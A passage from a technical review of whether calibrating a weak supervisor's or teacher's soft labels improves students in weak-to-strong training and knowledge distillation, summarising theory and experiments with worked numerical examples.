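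This limit is awkward for weak-to-strong training. A strong student is useful because it notices features that the supervisor misses, and calibration guarantees nothing about those features.

### Multicalibration

A stronger condition, multicalibration, asks for accurate scores within many groups at once. Futami and Ishida, who trace the idea to work on fairness by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, define it with two lists of functions. Each function c on the first list picks out a group of inputs, and each function w on the second picks out a range of scores. The scores are multicalibrated to within ε if

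|E[c(x) w(q) (y − q)]| ≤ ε

for every pair. Ordinary calibration is the case in which the only group is the whole pool. Adding the geometry feature to the first list, and a constant to the second, forces E[(q − y)h] to be small for that feature. The separate temperatures that Khan and Misri fitted to four groups of questions are a simple step in this direction.

The number of gold labels needed grows slowly with the number of groups checked. Futami and Ishida prove, for gold sets that contain only positives, that the error in estimating the worst violation scales as √(ln(2M)/n) for M pairs of functions and n items in each sample. Going from 10 pairs to 200 therefore about doubles the number of items needed for the same precision. But the definition multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the pool. If geometry is 2% of the pool and its scores are 0.30 too high, the violation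 is only 0.006. Getting the scores right within a small group still takes enough gold labels from that group.

At the far end of this approach, the map takes the whole input as well as the supervisor's label. Su, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, estimate

μ(x, s) = E[y | input x, supervisor's label s]

from gold data, then train a model on the estimates for the pool. Averaging μ over the labels that an input might receive gives the true rate for that input, so the target is right however biased the supervisor is.

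The difficulty is that the correction has to be learned from gold labels, and a supervisor that reads the same text as the student strictly adds no information beyond that text. The supervisor can still leave less to learn from the gold labels. A few hundred may be enough to learn that its scores on geometry are too high, but far too few to learn geometry. Su and colleagues make this precise for regression with squared error. When the correction is smooth enough compared with the true function, and the pool is much larger than the gold set, their method's worst-case error falls faster than that of any method that uses gold labels alone. They use held-out gold items to choose how much weight, including zero, to give the corrected labels.

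### Soft labels as a way to reduce noise

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, give the standard argument that good probabilities help a student with limited data. Suppose 70% of items like a given one are positive, and the student already predicts the correct probability, 0.7. A gold label pulls the prediction up with a force of 0.30 if it is "yes" and down with a force of 0.70 if it is "no". These pulls average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.46, whereas a soft label of 0.7 exerts no pull.

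Their first result generalises this. Replacing gold labels with the true probabilities never raises the variance of the training loss, and lowers it unless the loss is the same for every answer that could be correct. They tested the effect by training linear models on 5 to 500 items of simulated data with ten features. Training on the true probabilities gave clearly higher accuracy than training on ordinary labels when there were few items, and the advantage shrank as the number of items grew.

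In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) extend the argument to stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. They prove that if the student can represent the true probabilities, training on them leaves no noise in the gradient at the best solution. This advantage shrinks and eventually disappears as the probabilities become noisier.

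These results compare soft labels with gold labels, which vary at random when an item's answer is uncertain. A weak supervisor's hard labels don't vary in that way, because the same item always gets the same label. Their problem is systematic error, so the more relevant result is the one for imperfect soft labels. Menon and colleagues bound the average squared gap between the loss that the student minimises and the loss it would have on true answers by

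(variance of the loss)/N + C × (average distance between q and p\*)²,

where N is the number of training items, C is a constant and p\* is the true probability for each item. An earlier version of the paper, *Why distillation helps* (2020), points out that only the second term is left when N is unlimited. Weak-to-strong pools are usually large, so the second term is the one to watch. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) also bounds the student's error by the squared error of the teacher's probabilities.

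How much of that error can recalibration remove? Write r(q) for the true share of positives among items with score q. The average squared error then splits exactly in two:

E[(q − p\*)²] = E[(q − r(q))²] + E[(r(q) − p\*)²].

Recalibration can reduce the first part to zero, but it can't reduce the second, which measures how much the true probability varies among items with the same score. In the algebra and geometry example, the first part is already zero and the second is 0.04. In the example of the 100 similar items, the first part is 0.034 for the raw scores, and the second is zero if every item's true probability equals its group's true rate.

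To separate probability quality from accuracy, Menon and colleagues built artificial teachers that all gave the same answers but distorted the true probabilities to different degrees. At one extreme a true probability of 0.70 became 0.95, and at the other it became almost exactly 0.50. Linear students were most accurate when there was no distortion. By symmetry, with unlimited data these students would have found the same dividing line between the classes despite the distortion, so the loss in accuracy must come from limited data. This fits the copying argument. In an experiment with image classifiers, the best student also came from the teacher with the best probabilities rather than the most accurate one.

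Menon and colleagues warn that their bound is only an upper limit and may be loose, so a teacher with poor probabilities could still train a good student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that they never explain why a lower value of this loss should mean higher accuracy. The objection is fair, because only errors that move the student's probability across 0.5 change its answers, and the bound doesn't distinguish these from other errors.

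### Which label errors does the student inherit?

Li and Cai replace the upper limit with an exact formula, at the price of a simpler student. Theirs is linear and minimises squared error, so it learns the closest approximation to the labels that its features allow. Its error is

A + (the part of the label error that the student can represent),

where A is the part of the truth that lies beyond the student even with perfect labels. The formula explains the pair of situations mentioned at the start of this reference, where supervisors with the same error produced students with different errors. There A is 2:

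| | Label error the student can represent | Label error it can't represent | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second situation | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The student beats its supervisor in the first situation and does worse in the second. A correction that removed all of the 4 in the first situation would cut the label error by 80% without changing the student.

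The 100 similar items show how this can happen with a real calibration map. A student that gives them all the same answer can reproduce only the error in their average label. Temperature scaling cuts the labels' mean squared error, the usual measure of their quality, by more than half, from 0.034 to 0.014. But it cuts the squared error of their average only from 0.0135 to 0.0116, and the student still gives the wrong answer.

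If early stopping or a penalty on large weights keeps a student from fully fitting its labels, the student can even do better with inflated labels. In Li and Cai's example, the student moves only halfway from 0 to its target. If the true value is 1, perfect labels take it to 0.5 and labels of 2 take it to 1. By analogy, a supervisor's overconfidence may offset the underconfidence of a student trained only briefly, and correcting the labels would then make the student's probabilities worse. Halving all of the student's logits would lower its confidence but wouldn't change its answers.

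Unlabelled data can't show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without gold labels, but training on the same supervisor lowers the squared error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other. In a simulation, they also found that the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions but 0.34 when the errors had structure. All their experiments use synthetic data, and the formula doesn't cover a language model whose weights all change during training. Even so, gold labels should probably still be used to test the student as well as the supervisor's scores.

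### How tightly is the student tied to its supervisor?

Yao and colleagues ask how far a student can depart from its supervisor in accuracy and calibration. Their measure of disagreement, d, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. This is the extra log loss from using the student's probabilities when the supervisor's are the true ones, in units called nats. They also use this divergence to measure each model's error, by comparing it with the truth. Their first bound is

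|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C√d,

where C is a constant. It limits both the harm and the benefit. A student can't improve much on its supervisor without disagreeing with it, yet training on the supervisor's labels is an attempt to minimise disagreement.

The second bound concerns calibration. For yes/no tasks, it amounts to

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

Yao and colleagues conclude that the supervisor should be well calibrated and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. Their language-model experiments support the warning about long training. But the bound is very loose. A student that gives 0.74 wherever its supervisor gives 0.80 imitates it closely, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats, yet the bound still allows their ECEs to differ by √(1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 0.10. Either one could therefore be perfectly calibrated while the other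 has an ECE of 0.10.

Taken literally, the second bound can even fail. Take the perfectly calibrated but worthless supervisor from earlier, which gives every item 0.5 when half are positive. Suppose its student gives positives 0.51 and negatives 0.49. The divergence is 0.0002, so the bound allows an ECE of at most 0.014. But the student is always right and only 51% confident, so its ECE is 0.49. Its accuracy is 100%, compared with 50% for the supervisor, although its log loss is only slightly lower (0.673 instead of 0.693). Tiny differences in probability can carry a lot of information about the answer, so a small divergence from the supervisor does not guarantee similar calibration or accuracy.

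### Can labels become too soft?

In a related analysis, disagreement is where the student's improvement comes from. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that, on average over training runs,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + residual.

The residual disappears when the student matches what they call its posterior mean teacher, the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. If the supervisor were trained many times on different gold samples, each version would make some mistakes that the others don't, and a student that matched their average would avoid those mistakes. For squared error, they prove in a simplified model that a large enough student does match this average.

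Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the versions share. If every version is overconfident in the same way, the student will be too, and recalibration is one way to remove that shared error. Xu and colleagues found that systematic error contributed much more than random error to the students' log loss on a set of Amazon reviews, though miscalibration is only one possible source of systematic error.

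The same analysis contains an argument against softening labels. When cross-entropy measures the error, the student's bound improves as the student's predictions become more confident, if the other terms stay the same. In practice the other terms change too, so this doesn't show that inflated labels are better. Xu and colleagues tested softening more directly by moving labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer each label favoured. The accuracy of students trained with cross-entropy dropped rapidly as the labels became very uncertain. For example, a student can match a "yes" label of 0.5005 to within a thousandth and still give the wrong answer. Ordinary recalibration wouldn't make most labels nearly that soft, but on a hard task, many of a weak supervisor's corrected scores may be near 0.5.

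Their remedy is reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and label:

L = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

A label now pushes the student's logit with a force of p(1 − p) × logit(q). The push doesn't reverse when the student's probability p passes the label q, so even a label of 0.5005 keeps pushing the student towards a confident "yes". In the experiments, accuracy stayed high even with labels that close to 0.5.

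Under this loss, temperature scaling acts only as a lower learning rate, because dividing every label's logit by T divides every pull by T. Correcting some scores more than others matters more than it did under ordinary cross-entropy. At p = 0.5, a label of 0.99 now pulls 5.4 times as hard as a label of 0.70, up from about 2.5 times. For the 100 similar items, the student's answer now depends on the average logit, which is −1.33 with raw scores, −0.31 after temperature scaling and +0.17 after Platt scaling, so only Platt scaling gives the right answer.

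Reverse cross-entropy on its own had mixed results. Xu and colleagues compared it with ordinary cross-entropy for six model pairs on each of two preference datasets. It did better for all six on the helpfulness dataset, where students got only 66% to 71% of preference pairs right, but worse for five on the harmlessness dataset, where they got 93% to 97% right. Using it only for the least confident labels, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest, beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all 12 cases, by 0.03 to 3.2 points. Xu and colleagues define "least confident" as a fixed percentage of the labels, so temperature scaling wouldn't change which loss each label gets on these yes/no tasks. It would still change the targets used with ordinary cross-entropy.

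## Does calibrating the teacher help in ordinary distillation?

Knowledge distillation provides the most direct tests of whether calibrated soft labels make better students, because researchers can recalibrate a teacher without changing its answers and then train the same student again. Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the teacher is usually larger and more accurate than the student, and the student usually sees the true labels too. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs for image classification.

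### Seventeen teachers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two small image classifiers with each of 17 pretrained teachers and compared how well two properties of the teacher predicted the student's accuracy. They report R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains:

| Property of the teacher | R² for student WRN-16-2 | R² for student ShuffleNetV2 |
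|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Teachers with lower calibration error had more accurate students. Calibration error here means adaptive calibration error (ACE), which Kim and colleagues prefer to ECE because a student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. ACE covers all 100 classes, while ECE covers only the top answer. For each class, ACE sorts the images by the probability the teacher gives that class, divides them into groups of equal size, and compares each group's average probability with the share of its images that belong to the class.

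The correlation is striking, but the 17 teachers differ in architecture and size as well as calibration. Image classifiers also tend to be overconfident, so the better calibrated teachers probably give softer labels, and either the calibration or the softness could be helping the student. Both students learned from the same teachers, so their results are not independent evidence.

### Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5

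Kim and colleagues then divided each teacher's logits by 1.5, which left its answers unchanged, and repeated the distillation. On CIFAR-100, the training loss gave a weight of 0.1 to the true labels and 0.9 to matching the teacher. They kept the usual distillation temperature of 4 for both networks. This meant dividing the teacher's original logits by 6 in total and the student's by 4, so a student that matches its targets ends up with logits two-thirds the size of the teacher's original ones.

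Student accuracy improved in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairs. The changes ranged from −0.16 to +2.17 points, with a median of +0.47. Repeated runs of the same pair typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the smallest changes may be noise. The two largest gains came from the same student, MobileNet-V2. Adding the correction to MLLD, a more elaborate distillation method, raised accuracy for all 11 students by 0.21 to 1.44 points.

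On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the loss gave equal weight to the true labels and the teacher, and the distillation temperature was 1:

| Student | No teacher | Raw teacher | Softened teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 70.66% | 71.60% |
| MobileNet-V1 | 68.87% | 68.58% | 71.55% |

Distilling from the raw teacher made MobileNet-V1 slightly worse than training it without a teacher, and softening the teacher turned this into a gain of nearly 3 points. But plain distillation was a poor baseline for this student, since other distillation methods reached 72% to 73% without the correction. Adding the correction to MLLD gained 0.04 points for MobileNet-V1 and 0.30 points for ResNet-18.

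Why would overconfidence in a teacher hurt? Kim and colleagues treat an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture:

(1 − k) × calibrated probabilities + k × true label.

If the loss gives weight λ to the teacher and 1 − λ to the true label, the calibrated probabilities get a weight of only λ(1 − k), and the true label gets the rest. With λ = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and 40% of the teacher's weight goes to a label the student already has.

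This account assumes that the teacher is overconfident in the right answer, which is reasonable for a strong teacher on images it was trained on. A weak supervisor is often overconfident in a wrong answer, and its excess confidence then adds error instead of repeating the right answer.

### Did calibration do the work?

Kim and colleagues chose the temperature of 1.5 in advance and didn't fit it to held-out labels, so it didn't necessarily calibrate the teacher. They report what it did to two of them:

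| | ResNet32x4, before | After | WRN-40-2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident part of ECE | 9.3% | 1.2% | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| Underconfident part of ECE | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| ACE | 0.081 | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Student accuracy | 72.7% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 75.9% |

The temperature was slightly too high for ResNet32x4 and too low for WRN-40-2. With ResNet32x4, the student improved by a point even though ACE, which had predicted student accuracy so well across teachers, rose by more than half. ECE fell from 9.3% to 2.9%, so better calibration of the top answer could still explain the gain. But when Kim and colleagues varied the temperature for another student of the same teacher, every temperature from 1.5 to 3 helped, and the student did better with a somewhat underconfident teacher.

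Their explanation is that the true labels in the loss act as extremely overconfident labels, which an underconfident teacher balances out. This holds only if the student memorises individual images. Suppose 80% of the images like a given one are cats. The true labels of these images average 0.8 for "cat", so the best teacher for a student that averages over similar images is one that also gives 0.8. The student needs an underconfident teacher only if it fits each label separately, which is plausible after 240 passes through the training set, as here, but less so when a pretrained student trains briefly on a large pool.

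Correcting the teacher with a map fitted to held-out labels is a better test. Kim and colleagues did this for nine teachers using vector scaling, which has separate parameters for each class. It did no better than the rule-of-thumb temperature of 1.5. Vector scaling raised student accuracy by 0.08 to 0.82 points, 0.42 on average, while the fixed temperature raised it by 0.30 to 0.72 points, 0.47 on average. Training the teacher with mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised student accuracy by 0.96 points on average, but it also made the teachers more accurate, so the gain can't all be due to calibration.

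Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, had already fitted the temperature by minimising log loss on validation data. Their teachers were four ResNet image classifiers of different depths, trained on CIFAR-10. The fitted temperatures were between 1.29 and 1.47, and the correction reduced ECE from between 3.1% and 3.5% to between 1.4% and 2.1%. Nine students trained with and without the correction had these accuracies:

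| Teacher | Student ResNet-18 | Student ResNet-34 | Student ResNet-50 | Student ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.61 → 95.64 | 95.89 → 95.59 | | |
| ResNet-101 | 95.39 → 95.54 | 95.57 → 95.69 | 95.61 → 95.91 | |
| ResNet-152 | 95.41 → 95.51 | 95.69 → 95.77 | 95.51 → 95.93 | 95.64 → 95.92 |

Eight students improved, but the average gain was only 0.13 points. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Yang and Song conclude that larger teachers become better teachers once calibrated. The table supports this for the ResNet-34 student and barely supports it for ResNet-50, but ResNet-18 still did best with the smallest teacher.

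The comparison also changed the distillation temperature from its usual value to the fitted one. If the usual value was above 1.5, as it often is, the "calibrated" teachers gave sharper labels than the uncalibrated ones. This is another reason the experiment is weak evidence about calibration.

### Softening without true labels in the loss

If an underconfident teacher helps only by balancing the true labels, its advantage should disappear when the loss doesn't include them. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on the outputs of an identical network, with no true labels in the loss. As they raised the teacher's temperature, the student's accuracy improved considerably until about 2.5 and then levelled off. Its log loss also improved at first, but worsened at high temperatures.

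Morad and colleagues provide a larger comparison. They mainly studied Bayesian teachers, networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The teacher labels an image ten times with differently sampled weights and averages the probabilities, so labels are softer where the samples disagree. The team also tested Laplace teachers, which add this kind of uncertainty to the last layer of an already trained network. They expected both kinds to be better calibrated than ordinary teachers.

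They trained 12 pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-100, five times for each setting. Averaging their results over the pairs gives the following student accuracies when the loss contains no true labels and only the teacher's temperature changes:

| Teacher | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Bayesian | 73.6% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
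| Laplace | 73.8% | 73.6% | 73.1% |

With ordinary teachers, all 12 students improved at each step. A temperature of 4 is probably well above what calibration would require, since Yang and Song's fitted temperatures stayed below 1.5, although on an easier dataset. Further softening helped even with the Bayesian teachers, but ten of the Laplace teachers' 12 students did worse at 4 than at 1. The best temperature therefore isn't necessarily the calibrated one, though more softening doesn't always help.

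With an ordinary teacher at temperature 1, students averaged 70.8%, hardly more than the 70.6% with no teacher. A likely reason is that the student trains on the same images as the teacher. A teacher that has nearly memorised those images gives almost all the probability to the true label, so its soft labels are nearly the same as hard labels.

This also explains why a calibrated temperature may be too low for distillation. Calibration fits the temperature on validation images, but the student learns from training images, on which the teacher is much more confident. If a two-class teacher gives the true label of a training image a probability of 0.999, a temperature of 1.5 lowers it only to 0.99, while a temperature of 4 lowers it to 0.85. Much of the benefit of softening in these experiments may come from undoing the memorisation.

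A weak supervisor that scores a pool it hasn't trained on doesn't have this problem. Its raw labels are already less certain, and a temperature fitted to gold items from the same pool applies directly to those labels. The finding that teachers should be softer than calibration requires therefore gives little reason to soften a weak supervisor beyond its fitted temperature.

The number of classes matters too. With 100 classes, softening also brings out the similarities between classes that Hinton and colleagues wanted to pass on, but a yes/no task has none to show.

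### Softness in the right places

Softening can't explain all of the Bayesian teachers' advantage. For three of the pairs, Morad and colleagues tried teacher temperatures from 1 to 9 with student temperatures of 1, 2 and 4, and the Bayesian teacher produced the better student at every combination. For a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 teacher, the best and worst settings differed by 3.32 points with an ordinary teacher and 1.07 with a Bayesian one.

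When each teacher used the best of its six settings, the Bayesian teachers' students were more accurate than the ordinary teachers' students in all 12 pairs, by 0.81 to 4.27 points. Some of the Bayesian teachers were themselves more accurate, but two of the four types were ahead by less than 0.3 points, and their students still gained 0.81 to 4.27 points. The Laplace teachers were about half a point less accurate than the ordinary ones, yet 11 of their 12 students did better.

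The advantage was greatest when the student had little data, as the theory of soft labels predicts. For one pair, switching to a Bayesian teacher raised student accuracy from 41.6% to 52.5% with 5% of the training images, and from 72.4% to 75.3% with half of them. This part of the benefit should be smaller in a large weak-to-strong pool.

A temperature softens all items by the same rule, whereas a Bayesian teacher can soften the doubtful ones more. Zhang and Sabuncu tested how much varying the softness between items matters by holding the average softness constant. One group of students learned from ordinary label smoothing, which gave the true class a probability of about 0.85 on every image. For the other group, they set the teacher's temperature so that the true class averaged 0.85, with more on easy images and less on hard ones. The students with a teacher were more accurate on all three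 image datasets with both architectures.

They then replaced the teacher with artificial labels whose softness varied from image to image. These labels usually beat label smoothing when the less certain images got the softer ones, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the softness was assigned at random. The advantage therefore comes from knowing which items are doubtful. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't improve a weak supervisor's discrimination, meaning its ability to tell which items those are.

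A better-calibrated teacher can even be worse for distillation. Zhang and Sabuncu cite experiments by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), who found that training a teacher with label smoothing improves its calibration but makes distillation from it less effective. The suggested reason is that smoothing erases information about how similar the classes are. Morad and colleagues also tried an existing method that fine-tunes teachers to give better probabilities, but it had no consistent benefit, changing student accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.49 points.

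*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes correcting each item's label separately instead of using one temperature for all items. Each corrected label must have an uncertainty suited to the item's difficulty, put a minimum share of probability on classes related to the true one, and put at most a small share on clearly incompatible classes. But the method uses the true label to define the related classes, so it can't correct a pool that has only weak labels.

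### Corrected predictions in place of true labels

True labels in the loss also protect the student from the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.95 to the wrong answer on a two-class item, and the loss weights teacher and truth equally. The right answer still gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, so the combined target favours it. In weak-to-strong training, the right answer would get only 0.05. Recalibrating the supervisor's confidence to 0.80 would raise that to 0.20, making the mistake less harmful, but the target would still favour the wrong answer.

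Two studies come closer to that situation because the corrected predictions replace true labels. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. Their main experiment had true labels for 24,966 images from a video game but none for the real street photographs they wanted the network to handle. A teacher, whose weights were a running average of the student's, labelled the photographs. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover together, calculated for each class and then averaged.

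| Labels on the photographs | mIoU | ECE of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 12.6% |
| Raw soft | 61.3 | 8.6% |
| Calibrated soft | 67.5 | 6.8% |
| Hard and raw soft | 68.6 | 10.5% |
| Hard and calibrated soft | 69.4 | 5.8% |

Replacing hard labels with raw soft ones lowered performance by 7.0 points, and calibration recovered 6.2 of them. Calibrated soft labels alone were still slightly worse than hard labels, but adding them to the hard labels gave the best result. Across ten combinations of method and dataset, including microscope images, the full method gained 0.7 to 1.8 points.

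Li and colleagues support their emphasis on calibration with a theoretical argument. If a soft label equals the true probability of each class, its cross-entropy loss is

−Σ P(y = c | x) ln p_c,

where p_c is the student's probability for class c. This is also the expected loss from a hard label drawn at random with those probabilities. They infer that perfectly calibrated soft labels provide the same supervision as hard labels, so when soft labels do clearly worse, they must be miscalibrated.

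The equation is correct for randomly drawn labels, but the hard labels in the experiment were always the teacher's top answer. In the earlier example of a student that already predicts the true probability of 0.7, the pulls of randomly drawn labels average zero, which matches the soft label. The top answer is "yes" every time, so it always pulls the student's prediction up by 0.3. Top-answer labels and soft labels can therefore produce different students even when the teacher's probabilities are perfect, and a gap between those students doesn't prove the teacher is miscalibrated. The argument also holds only if the teacher gives the true probability for each item, which is a stronger condition than calibration.

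The raw soft labels may also have failed because the teacher is an average of recent versions of the student. Its probabilities are close to the student's own, so training on them changes the student little, whereas hard labels keep pushing the student towards a definite answer. A fixed weak supervisor differs much more from its student, so its raw soft labels needn't fail for this reason.

A small network made the correction by choosing a separate temperature for each pixel. To train it, Li and colleagues updated a copy of the student on the corrected labels, measured the copy's loss on mixtures of game images and photographs, and adjusted the temperatures to reduce that loss. The temperatures were therefore chosen to help the student, not fitted to gold labels from the photographs, and calibration improved as a by-product. The results show that changing the confidence of soft labels can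 matter a lot, but not that fitting a map to gold labels would have had the same effect.

Gu, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-D*, fitted their correction to held-out labels. They classified heart ultrasound videos by the severity of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, using 9,117 videos from 2,572 examinations. They trained a network for 20 epochs and recorded its predictions for every training video after each epoch. They then averaged each video's predictions into a soft label and trained a new network of the same design on the soft labels instead of the true ones. In two versions, they corrected the soft labels with a map fitted to the validation set, using either temperature scaling (with a fitted temperature of 1.43) or Dirichlet calibration.

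| Training labels | Accuracy per video | Accuracy per examination | ECE per examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.5% | 79.0% | 13.8% |
| Uncorrected soft labels | 77.3% | 83.6% | 7.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 78.6% | 80.8% | 8.9% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 78.7% | 82.0% | 7.1% |

The corrections raised accuracy on single videos by about 1.3 points but lowered it by 1.6 to 2.8 points when the predictions for each examination were combined. Neither result is strong. The test set held about 257 examinations, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. The uncorrected labels were averages of probabilities while the corrected ones were averages of logits, so calibration wasn't the only difference. The calibration map was fitted on validation videos but applied to videos the network had trained on, where the network was probably more confident.

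All three kinds of soft label most clearly improved the student's own calibration. *Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2024) found a similar pattern with ordinary classifiers. On synthetic data, methods that learn from soft labels consistently beat methods that learn from hard ones. On a real dataset with confidence scores, the soft-label methods matched the hard-label methods at predicting the hard labels and gave more accurate confidence estimates.

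Good calibration also doesn't make up for a teacher's lack of accuracy. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher had relatively stable calibration but lower accuracy than the other teachers, and its student could not significantly improve on it. However, that student wasn't a stronger pretrained model, so it had less knowledge of its own to apply to the task than a strong student would.

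### Language models as teachers

Evidence from language-model annotators is thinner. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* trained BERT, a small language model, on scores and stated confidences from GPT-5-nano. If the annotator chose one of ten scores with 82% confidence, that score got 0.82 in the soft label and the other nine got 0.02 each. BERT's probabilities had a lower ECE than the annotator's stated confidences. But this compares a student with its teacher, so it doesn't show whether correcting the confidences first would have improved the student. The equal split also treats neighbouring scores as no more likely than distant ones.

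*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) started from a badly overconfident teacher. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its average confidence was 74.5% but its accuracy only 44.7%. The study replaced the teacher's output probabilities with those of probes, small classifiers that take the teacher's internal activations as input. Student accuracies, in per cent, were:

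| Source of the soft labels | 333 training items | 667 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output probabilities | 25.4 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Logistic probe | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Small neural-network probe | 27.8 | 25.9 | 28.3 |

The probes raised the students' accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 points, though it stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The study attributes the students' better calibration to probe labels that reflect genuine uncertainty. But a probe can also change which answer a label favours and how the items rank, so the gain in accuracy may have come from better answers. Temperature scaling would have been a useful comparison, because it could have removed most of the 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy without changing any of the teacher's answers.

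## Does recalibration help when the student is stronger than its supervisor?

No published experiment seems to test this directly. A direct test would train the same strong student twice on the same pool of examples, once on a supervisor's raw soft labels and once on those labels corrected with a map fitted on gold labels, and compare the accuracies. The closest evidence comes from experiments that measured calibration without correcting it, or that changed the labels' confidence in some other way.

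The missing experiment would need many runs. In ordinary distillation, softening the teacher typically raised student accuracy by about half a point, and weak-to-strong results vary more than that from run to run. For example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on science questions in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, using labels from each of five small models. They ran each pairing three times, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.8 points. With that much variation, three runs per condition can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 points, and detecting half a point takes about 20 runs. The experiment should also test several temperatures above and below the fitted one, because if it tested only the fitted temperature, any gain could come from the labels being softer rather than calibrated.

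### How much was there to correct?

Burns and colleagues remark that weak labels were typically well calibrated. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because their supervisors hadn't been trained with the reinforcement learning that tends to make language models overconfident. A supervisor that started as a chatbot may need much more correction.

Their students still fell far short of the strong ceiling. With plain training on weak labels, the largest student paired with the smallest supervisor had a median PGR of about 25% on the language tasks, and PGR was usually around 10% in reward modelling. One reason is that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed noticeably more than that. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because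 a calibrated score of 0.8 still favours the wrong answer for one item in five.

Yao and colleagues report calibration figures for models that judge which of two chatbot replies is more harmless. Trained on gold labels, their smallest Pythia model was 92.45% accurate with an ECE of 0.049, and their smallest GPT-2 model was 90.95% accurate with an ECE of 0.042. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.01 on 4,000 test pairs by chance, so these supervisors had some miscalibration to correct. If the error were all overconfidence, say an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 92%, a temperature of about 1.4 would roughly remove it.

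Yao and colleagues didn't test recalibration, but they paired Pythia supervisors and students of different sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger students tended to have a larger expected calibration error (ECE). As the supervisor grew, the student became more accurate, while its ECE first fell and then rose. The researchers explain this U-shape as a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and how far the student departs from the supervisor. That fits their theory, but a larger supervisor also makes fewer and different mistakes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of its calibration.

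As the students trained longer, they imitated the smallest supervisor more closely, and their ECE improved while their accuracy fell. The largest GPT-2 student became less accurate than its supervisor. A low ECE is therefore an unreliable sign that weak-to-strong training has gone well. Good calibration also doesn't require giving up accuracy, because fitting a temperature to the finished student on gold labels corrects its confidence without changing its answers.

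### Adding the student's own answer to the label

Burns and colleagues' largest gains on language tasks came from an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces the weak label q with a mixture of q and the student's current hard answer ŷ, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

target = (1 − α)q + αŷ.

The weight α rises steadily over the first 20% of training, from 0 to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. Since the supervisors were already well calibrated, the gain must have come mainly from the student's own knowledge, and Burns and colleagues did find that the loss made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

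Recalibration could still interact with this loss. Suppose the student answers "yes" but the weak label is 0.05. With α = 0.25, the target is 0.29, which pulls the student towards "no". If gold labels show that 40% of items with this score are positive, the corrected label is 0.40 and the target becomes 0.55, so the student keeps its answer. In general, the target favours a student's "yes" once

α > (0.5 − q)/(1 − q).

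For a student whose maximum α is 0.5, this works out as follows:

| Weak label | Target at α = 0.25 | Target at α = 0.5 | α needed to favour "yes" | Training completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.525 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 15% |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 7% |

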